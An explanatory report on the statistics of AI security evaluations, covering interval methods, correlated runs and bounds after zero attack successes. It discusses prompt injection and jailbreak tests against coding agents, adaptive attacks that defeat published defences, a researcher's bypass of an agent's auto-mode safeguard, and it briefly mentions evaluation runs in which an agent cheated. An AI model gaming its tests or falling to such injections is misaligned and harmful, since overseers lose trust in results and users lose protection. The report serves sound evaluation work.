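The usual 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended this interval for evaluations with many questions and suggested printing the standard error in parentheses under every score.

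The approximation has a weakness, because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one when n is small. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where each candidate rate supplies its own standard error. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

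The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities and no bell curve. If x runs succeeded, its lower end L is the rate at which x or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end U is the rate at which x or fewer would:

Σ (from k = x to n) C(n, k) Lᵏ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) Uᵏ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Standard statistical software calculates all three intervals.

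| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 of 100 | 76% to 90% | 74% to 89% | 74% to 90% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

The choice of method hardly matters for 83 successes in 100, the example ISED used. For one success in ten, the normal approximation gives an interval that includes negative success rates. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs of Zero Energy. For that result, the approximation gives an interval of zero width at 100%, though an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in all 11 runs about one time in 12. The interval also has zero width when there are no successes, a case that has its own methods.

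Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on the cyber range The Last Ones. The exact interval for its success rate is wide, from 7% to 65%, but it covers only the variation between runs on that range. A thousand more runs there would narrow the interval but would not show how often the model succeeds on other networks.

### Small samples

Many security tests are small. Kassianik and colleagues tested agents on 39 Cybench tasks, and AISI's capture-the-flag set has 71. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well common intervals work at such sizes. They generated 80,000 artificial sets of results with known true rates, each covering 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often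 with fewer questions.

The bootstrap also performed badly. In this method, the evaluator draws thousands of random samples from the results, with replacement, and measures how much the success rate varies among them. If all ten runs succeeded, every sample has a rate of 100%, so the bootstrap, like the normal approximation, gives an interval of zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which first assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely and then updates that assumption with the results. For three successes in ten, the Bayesian interval is about 11% to 61%. They consider the exact interval too wide, because it usually contains the true rate more than 95% of the time. The extra width seems acceptable when a report makes a safety claim from very few runs, because an interval that is too narrow then does more harm than one that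 is slightly too wide.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports further simulations for samples below 100. They support the Wilson interval for single rates and show that bootstrap intervals are overconfident almost everywhere. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that would leave most cyber range results without an interval. The exact interval's guarantee holds for any number of independent runs, so printing that interval beside the raw count is better than printing the rate alone.

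### Why ten runs on 20 tasks are not 200 observations

Evaluators often run an agent several times on each task. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks give 200 results, but these are not 200 independent pieces of evidence about how the agent would perform on similar tasks. If the agent has already failed a task nine times, a tenth failure adds little information.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the results within a task are. It is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, every task is equally hard for the agent, and repeated runs are as informative as new tasks. If ρ is 1, the agent either always or never solves a given task. For n runs in total and m runs per task,

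effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 runs per question. It ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. With ten runs on each of 20 tasks, those values give

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.304) ≈ 54

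200 / (1 + 9 × 0.774) ≈ 25

The table shows the consequence for an invented agent that succeeds in 60 of the 200 runs, or 30%. The intervals are approximate because they use the Wilson formula with the effective sample size in place of n.

| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% interval for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 24% to 37% |
| 0.304 | 54 | 19% to 43% |
| 0.774 | 25 | 16% to 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% to 52% |

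If ρ were in the same range for AISI's 710 runs per model, ten on each of 71 tasks, they would give as much information as between 89 and 190 independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a sign of consistency, and the more consistent an agent is, the less information repeated runs on the same task add.

An evaluator can also avoid estimating ρ by calculating each task's success rate and treating those 20 rates as the data. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents that analyse biological data, does this for 146 tasks with three runs each. Pooling the runs instead can make the standard error too small. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but pooling all 400 runs gave 2.5. Increasing the runs per task to 100 reduced the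 pooled figure further, although the simulation still had only 20 tasks.

Pooling also gives the wrong answer for benchmark accuracy, but the error is in the other direction. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports 512 runs of a small coding agent, four on each of 128 tasks, with a success rate of about 19.5%. The pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. That is too large for the success rate on those same tasks, where the correct figure is only 1.01 points because the agent nearly always repeated its result on a given task. For the success rate on similar tasks, the effective sample size formula gives about 3.0 points, with a ρ of 0.66, so the pooled figure is too small.

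If each run costs the same, adding tasks is usually better than adding runs. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when variation between tasks is five times the variation within them, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks have a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs on ten tasks. But cyber ranges are expensive to build, so an evaluator may have no more tasks to add. In that case, extra runs still show how consistent the agent is on the existing tasks.

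Tasks can also resemble one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied school mathematics problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between results on problems from the same template (ρ) was 0.74, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

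A prompt injection test with ten attack templates and ten wordings of each could have the same flaw, so its report should give the number of templates as well as the number of attacks. The correlation within groups can also be much weaker. For software tasks from the same code repository, Qiu found a typical ρ of 0.037, at which 100 tasks in groups of ten give as much information as 75 independent tasks.

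Statistical corrections for grouped tasks work poorly when there are very few groups. Qiu tried a standard correction, resampling whole repositories, on tests with 40 software tasks. When the tasks came from two repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. When all the tasks came from one repository, none of the intervals contained it. Results from a single group can't show how much groups differ, so the evaluator has to estimate that difference from earlier tests.

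### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Agent A solves 70, with a Wilson interval of 60% to 78%, and Agent B solves 80, with a Wilson interval of 71% to 87%. Because the intervals overlap, a reader might conclude that the test found no real difference.

The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference between the agents, because both intervals include uncertainty about how hard the tasks are, and the two agents had the same tasks. A paired comparison removes that shared uncertainty by using only the tasks on which the agents' results differed. Suppose B solved 12 tasks that A failed, and A solved two that B failed. If the agents were equally good, each of these 14 tasks would be equally likely to favor either agent, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

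If b tasks were solved only by B and c only by A, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 3.6 percentage points here. For small samples, Arawjo recommends a version by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of tasks. It gives a 95% interval for B's advantage of about 2 to 17 points, which excludes zero.

The same totals could also support the opposite conclusion. If B had solved 25 tasks that A failed and A had solved 15 that B failed, the scores would still be 80 and 70, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two scores, so a report that compares agents should publish results for each task, or at least the number of tasks each agent solved that the other failed. With several runs per task, the evaluator should calculate the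 difference in success rates for each task and treat those differences as the data.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. This is a very cautious rule for claiming that one agent is better. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the 95% intervals separate only when the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, but a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at 2.8. A developer who treats overlapping intervals as proof that a new model is no better at hacking than the last one could therefore miss a real increase.

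Sometimes the overlap leads to the right conclusion. ISED's example compared scores of 83 and 87 out of 100. Even if the higher-scoring model had solved every task the other did plus four more, a four-to-zero split would happen by chance one time in eight.

Small test sets can detect only large differences, even with pairing. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, an evaluation needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. With AISI's 71 tasks, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 11 points, even assuming enough runs to remove all variation within tasks. "We found no significant difference" is therefore a weak statement unless the report also gives the smallest difference the test could have detected.

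Repeating a test on an unchanged agent is a useful check on any comparison. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports such a repeat on simulated shop-service tasks, run three days after the first test. The average success rate did not change, but the 95% interval for the change ran from about −7 to +7 percentage points. The researchers therefore treat differences of a few points on those tasks as noise.

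### What no interval covers

All these formulas assume that the evaluator measured the right thing and that the observed rate differs from the true one only by chance. But scoring decisions can also matter a lot. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the cheating runs instead of counting them as failures moved the estimated time horizon far above the top of the original 95% interval.

Scoring errors do not average out as a test grows. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50%, but the scoring program also accepts one failed run in ten. The recorded rate will be about 55%. With 100 independent runs, the interval is roughly 45% to 64%, which includes the true rate, but with 10,000 runs it narrows to 54% to 56%, which does not.

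If a language model does the scoring, the evaluator can estimate and correct its errors with prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends. People grade a random sample of the results, and the evaluator measures how far the model's grades differ from theirs, adjusts the overall score accordingly, and widens the interval to reflect the sample's size. High agreement between the model and the human graders does not replace this correction. For ratings on a five-point scale, Arawjo found that the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it.

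Weak elicitation is harder to correct, because the evaluator doesn't know how much better the agent could have done. GPT-4 Turbo's first score on buffer overflows could have had a very narrow interval and still been far from its score with a better scaffold. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes between errors that shrink with more data, such as those from the choice of questions, and the effects of fixed choices, such as the model's settings and the scoring method. More runs with the same choices don't reduce those effects. The evaluator has to try other settings and report how the result changes, such as by giving the success rate with two scaffolds and three token budgets.

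Unrepresentative tasks cause a similar problem. An interval for similar tasks relies on the assumption that the test tasks are like random draws from a larger population, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. Security evaluators rarely draw tasks at random. They use tasks from past competitions or those they had the resources to build. Tests of resistance have a further problem. Attackers choose the attacks that work best, so an average over a population of attacks, however precise, doesn't describe an attacker who keeps using the most successful one.

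### Error bars that look alike

Charts often show uncertainty as a thin line through each score, but that line can represent very different quantities. For example, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran a coding agent ten times through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its average score was 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across the ten passes. The table shows five bands that a chart could draw around that average. The last three are calculated from the published mean and standard deviation.

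| Band | Range | What it describes | Effect of more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum to maximum | 28.8% to 32.4% | The worst and best of ten passes | Stays the same or widens |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 30.4% to 32.4% | The usual spread of single passes | Settles at a fixed width |
| Mean ± one standard error | 31.1% to 31.7% | Precision of the average on these tasks, at roughly 68% confidence | Shrinks |
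| 95% interval, same tasks | 30.7% to 32.1% | Precision of the average on these tasks | Shrinks |
| 95% interval, similar tasks | About 28% to 35% | Performance on other tasks of this kind | Hardly changes without more tasks |

All five bands come from the same 5,000 runs, but the widest is about 12 times as wide as the narrowest. Even the widest assumes that the tasks are independent, and it would need to be wider to cover tasks from repositories outside the benchmark. A developer who wanted to look precise could report the standard error without labeling it, and many readers would mistake it for a 95% interval.

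A minimum-to-maximum band is particularly easy to misread. It widens as evaluators run more passes, so a more careful evaluation may look less certain. It can still be the most useful band for judging danger if the report gives the number of passes.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference paper checklist under which authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it and which sources of variation it captures. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and logistics problems, had only three passes, so it reports standard deviations and labels them as descriptive, not as confidence intervals.

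*BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, states that its intervals reflect variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. That wording is a good example to follow because it stops readers from applying the interval to other tasks. The method for computing the intervals is weaker, because the researchers used a bootstrap on only five overall scores, which are probably too few for it to work well.

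### A complete statement of confidence

A report can fit the necessary information into one paragraph. The example below continues the invented case of 60 successes in 200 runs, with ρ estimated at 0.77. It gives numbers instead of a vague phrase such as "fairly certain".

> The agent succeeded in 60 of 200 runs (30%), with ten runs on each of 20 capture-the-flag tasks and a budget of 10 million tokens per run. The 95% confidence interval for similar tasks is 16% to 50%. We used the Wilson formula with an effective sample size of 25, because results within a task were strongly correlated (ρ = 0.77, estimated from these runs). The interval accounts for variation between runs and the choice of tasks, but not the choice of scaffold, since we tested only one. Two people checked all 60 successes, but the interval does not account for scoring errors. The tasks come from student competitions, so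 the interval does not apply to attacks on company networks.

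## What can be said when no attack succeeds

An agent that resists every attack in a test has a measured attack success rate of 0%, but its true rate may be higher. Evaluators can calculate an upper bound for the true rate, though the bound holds only for attacks like those in the test.

### A test with 720 failed attacks

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode replaces the prompts that ask users to approve commands. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment. Separate probes scan for hidden instructions in what the agent reads.

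Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which also attacked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for comparison. The testers used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per system. An attack counted as a success only if it led to an action that would have irreversibly harmed the user outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing.

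| System | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | None | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, OpenAI's similar mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None ("Full Access") | 19.03% |

Anthropic states its main result precisely, saying that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three named models running auto mode. It also discloses that both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review.

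Other statements went further. The same announcement says that auto mode "protects against prompt injections", without mentioning the test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic, who had said a few weeks earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop one other kind of attack.

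The test is also weak evidence that auto mode made the difference. If the 0.09% covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it. A browser test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 provides much stronger evidence. Attacks by professional testers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the older Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but in 0.08% with auto mode.

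### The upper bound after zero successes

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 720 attempts are independent, the bound is 0.42%. If only the 72 scenarios are, it is 4.1%.

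When p is small, it is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The shortcut gives 0.42% for 720 attempts and 4.2% for 72. For only ten attempts, it gives 30%, while the full formula gives 26%.

These bounds put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, because a success rate can't be below zero. The exact interval described earlier allows 2.5% at each end, which gives upper ends of 0.51% and 5.0%. A report should therefore say which method it used.

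The choice between 720 and 72 depends on what the claim covers. The 0.42% bound applies to the average success rate on the same 72 scenarios, provided the repeated attempts at each one are independent. A claim about other, similar scenarios needs the 4.1% bound, because an agent might respond to a given scenario the same way every time, and the nine repeats would then add no information. Evaluators can't calculate an effective sample size because all the results are zero, which leaves no variation to measure.

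Even a bound of 4.1% is too low if the scenarios resemble one another. If the 72 scenarios were variations on 12 basic attacks, and variations of the same attack always had the same result, the bound would be 22%. Testing three Claude models doesn't lower the bound, because all three faced the same scenarios.

### Why the bound does not cover new attacks

The bound relies on the argument that a higher success rate would probably have produced at least one success. That argument doesn't apply to a kind of attack that nobody tried. Trajectory Labs would have recorded the same 720 failures whether such an attack always works or never does.

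Drawing the scenarios at random from all existing attacks would help but not solve the problem. Suppose 3% of those attacks always work and the rest never do. A random sample of 72 would miss all the working attacks about 11% of the time. The evaluator would then report an upper bound of 4.1%, which is correct for the average attack. But an attacker who had found one of the working attacks would use it every time and always succeed.

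Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, used attacks outside the Trajectory Labs set and succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs.

Both results can be true because they concern different attacks. The Trajectory Labs result supports the claim that three models in auto mode resisted a particular set of injections they had not seen before. Rehberger's result supports the claim that an attacker can get past auto mode in at least one way, and one genuine success is enough to disprove a claim that no attack works. His runs are too few for a precise rate, since the exact 95% interval for three successes in five runs is 15% to 95%. Crosley notes that Rehberger warned against treating his figures as a general success rate.

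The two results may also differ in what was counted. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a prompt injection in the classic sense. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. A claim about prompt injection could therefore still hold despite Rehberger's result if the term is defined narrowly. But an attacker's program would still have run on the user's computer, so a report should state which routes to that harm the test covered.

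### Attacks written for the system under test

Evaluators are less likely to miss an attack if people or software develop new ones against the system they are testing. In CAISI's hijacking study, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The study used AgentDojo, an open-source test with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, so those results alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

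The testers developed their attacks in the office setting, and the same attacks also worked when CAISI tried them in the other three settings. Attackers may therefore not need to know much about the setting in which a company uses its agent.

The study covers one model that is now old, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents. The problem with the original test is still relevant. The attacks were older than the model, so the model's developer could have prepared for them.

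Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its own rules. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat it from four general ones, three automated and one that relied on people. All four use the results of failed attempts to improve the next ones. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring program.

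The human part of the study was an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, an automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A failed automated search is therefore weaker evidence of security than a failed search by many skilled people.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power it would take. They also used different tests for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. The figures also don't show that 90% of attacks would succeed against a product on sale today. They conclude that the best result a defence can get is that testers try as hard as possible and "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

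Later studies found the same pattern in newer models, though often with lower success rates. BrowseSafe++, described earlier, found a large gap between fixed and adaptive injections in 2026. For jailbreaks, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost no effect, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

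A report that calls its attacks "adaptive" should state what they were tuned against. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among the models in the results. Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack competitions, found that attacks that broke weaker models barely transferred to stronger ones. So when attacks tuned on an older model all fail against a newer one, that is weak evidence that attacks tuned on the newer model would fail too.

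Anthropic's coding test for Opus 5 has a milder form of the same limitation. The automated attacker, Gray Swan's Shade tool, practised on the test scenarios but against earlier models. Anthropic had previously also reported on bug bounties in which participants attacked the latest model directly, but the Opus 5 bounty had not started when the system card came out.

The announcement of auto mode includes one test of the safeguard itself. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic never saw. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, so the classifier alone would not have stopped everything. This is consistent with the zero in the Trajectory Labs test, because a prompt injection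 also has to get past the probes and persuade the model.

### When the attacker can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, as before, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has still succeeded in only one, so the rate remains 1%. An average success rate of 1% on a single attempt could therefore mean a rate anywhere from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts.

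Most published results are well below the formula's prediction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model from a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. The table compares these and other results with the formula's predictions from the success rate on one attempt.

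| Agent's model and source | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured rate | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

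The formula overestimates the success rate for repeated attempts because some scenarios are much harder for the attacker than others. It also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, so it can underestimate the rate for someone who changes the attack after each attempt. Evaluators should therefore measure the rate for repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

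Reports should give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In the coding test, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the scenarios. Reporting only the first figure would make the agent seem almost immune, even though a persistent attacker got through in about a third of the scenarios.

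Anthropic argues that this kind of test gives the attacker unrealistic advantages, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. That objection is reasonable for an attack on one company, but Anthropic also points out that a single injection on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents each read the page once and the success rate were 0.42%, the lower of the two bounds for the Trajectory Labs test, the attacker would hijack about 42 of them on average.

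### What a claim of resistance has to state

A claim that an agent resisted attack needs at least five details, each of which can change the result: what the attackers knew, how much effort they made, how many attempts they had, whether they adapted their attacks to this system, and which harms counted as a successful attack.

Effort is what reports most often leave vague, though it can be expressed in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests by the research organisation FAR.AI of how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Readers can tell from this figure that the result doesn't cover an attacker with $50,000. Reports on prompt injection tests could state their results in the same way.

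The table applies the five details to the Trajectory Labs test.

| Detail | In Anthropic's account of the test | Example of its effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Not stated | Against one defence, full knowledge of how it worked raised success from 76% to 95% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Effort | Not stated | No universal jailbreak of two models below an estimated $14,000 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) |
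| Number of attempts | Ten per scenario | Allowing 200 attempts raised success from 17.8% to 78.6% (VentureBeat) |
| Adaptation | Tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 | New attacks raised success from 11% to 81% (CAISI) |
| Harm counted | Irreversible actions that could harm the user | Running a malicious program often worked, while a combined theft and ransom task rarely did (CAISI) |

A claim that no attack succeeded also has to name the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, but attacks often hijacked the same model when it used a graphical interface. A company that read only the coding result would have had no warning of this risk before letting the agent operate a browser.

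### What fixed attack sets are still good for

Fixed sets of attacks have an advantage over adaptive ones for comparing agents, because every agent faces the same attacks. If evaluators write new attacks for each agent, a difference in success rates may reflect how skilled or lucky the attack writers were.

Comparing agents on a fixed set of attacks is fair only if the set doesn't favour one of them. Anthropic uses a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. It warns that the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others, because participants had developed attacks against that model. On this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the same benchmark, which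 is the kind of claim a fixed set can support.

Readers also need to know how the successes were spread over the scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83% in Auto-review mode corresponds to 42 successful attempts. With ten attempts per scenario, these could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. A split of five scenarios to zero between Sol and a Claude model would occur by chance one time in 16, while a split of 42 to zero would almost never occur by chance. Without safeguards, Sol's 137 successes must have come from at least 14 scenarios, so that difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

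A fixed set of attacks stops being useful for ranking when nearly all of them fail. Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because several generations of its models had scored at or near the maximum and could not be told apart.

Such a set can still catch regressions, where an update makes an agent worse. If an attack that failed last month succeeds today, something may have changed, and the developer can investigate that attack. The same formulas as before give the chance of catching a regression. If an update raises the true success rate from zero to 1%, 720 independent attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. But if the agent always responds to a given scenario in the same way, 72 scenarios would reveal the change only about half the time.

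## What results on a private test set can justify

A fixed set of tasks or attacks gives misleading results once developers have prepared for it, so many evaluators keep theirs private. Trajectory Labs, for example, had not shown Anthropic its 72 scenarios. A good score on a private set is less likely to be the result of preparation. But readers have to trust the evaluator's account of what the test contained, and each use makes the set less secret.

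### Hidden from whom

A report that calls its tasks "private" should say who had no access to them, because each kind of secrecy prevents a different problem.

| Hidden from | What this prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | The model recalls answers it has already seen | Evaluators have to keep writing new tasks |
| The developer | Staff tune the model or its safeguards to the test | The developer can't point out faulty tasks or fix the weaknesses found |
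| The public | Tasks end up in later training data, and attackers copy attacks that work | Readers can't check the tasks' relevance, difficulty or scoring |
| Other evaluators | Tasks leak through more people | Nobody else can repeat the test |

Tasks written after a model was finished can't be in its training data, even if they are public. A developer's internal benchmark is hidden from the public but not from the people training the model, so calling it private gives no assurance that the developer didn't train for it.

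Publishing a test can let models memorize much of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on how much of various public test sets they could write out from memory. An item counted only if the model reproduced the complete question and the reference answer. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When asked to solve one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the following ones in order.

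A model may also gain an advantage without seeing any of the tasks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model trained on how capture-the-flag tasks are usually built could do better on new ones. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, none of the four kinds of secrecy would prevent that advantage.

When evaluators keep their tasks private from each other, agreement between their results can be more informative. AISI and Irregular each used their own private tasks to study large token budgets. Neither could repeat the other's test, but because the task sets were separate, a faulty task in one could not explain why both organisations found the same pattern.

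### What readers cannot check

AgentRedBench is a prompt injection test in which agents use services such as Gmail and Salesforce. Its 215 main scenarios are private. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash.

Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 scenarios, kept the 648 in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, and took the final 215 from those. They therefore describe the success rates as upper bounds and endorse only the ranking of the models. A reader unaware of this selection would judge Gemini 3 Flash much more harshly than the test justifies. The selection probably also biases the ranking against Haiku, because the scenarios were chosen for attacks that had worked on it.

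Faulty tasks are also hard for outsiders to find. In an earlier version of Dingeto and Leeney's test, 12 scenarios referred to items that did not exist, such as a "Project Alpha channel". Some agents reported that the item was missing and others invented a substitute, so the verdict partly depended on how an agent reacted to a broken task. Dingeto and Leeney corrected the scenarios before the final test, and the results moved by no more than three percentage points. They do not release the scenarios or transcripts, so nobody else could have found the mistake.

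### How a private set wears out

Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send every task there. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that the developer receives the tasks in plain text and could log them by accident, even after promising or signing a contract not to. Evaluating agents exposes more, because the scaffold sends the model the history of the run at each step. By the end of a successful run, the developer's servers have received both the task and a worked solution.

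ARC Prize, which runs a competition on abstract puzzles, has a fully private set of 120 tasks for final competition scores and calls another 120 "semi-private" because commercial models have already processed them (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate graphical interfaces, rules out running its private tasks on a company's servers unless the company agrees not to train on them, let staff read them, or keep them beyond brief operating logs. Evaluators can avoid the issue with open-weight models by running them on their own machines.

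A private test set can also become less reliable even if nobody outside the evaluator has seen its tasks. If a developer submits a model every month and keeps only the changes that raised its score, some of those changes will have helped by chance on these particular tasks, and the model will gradually overfit to the test.

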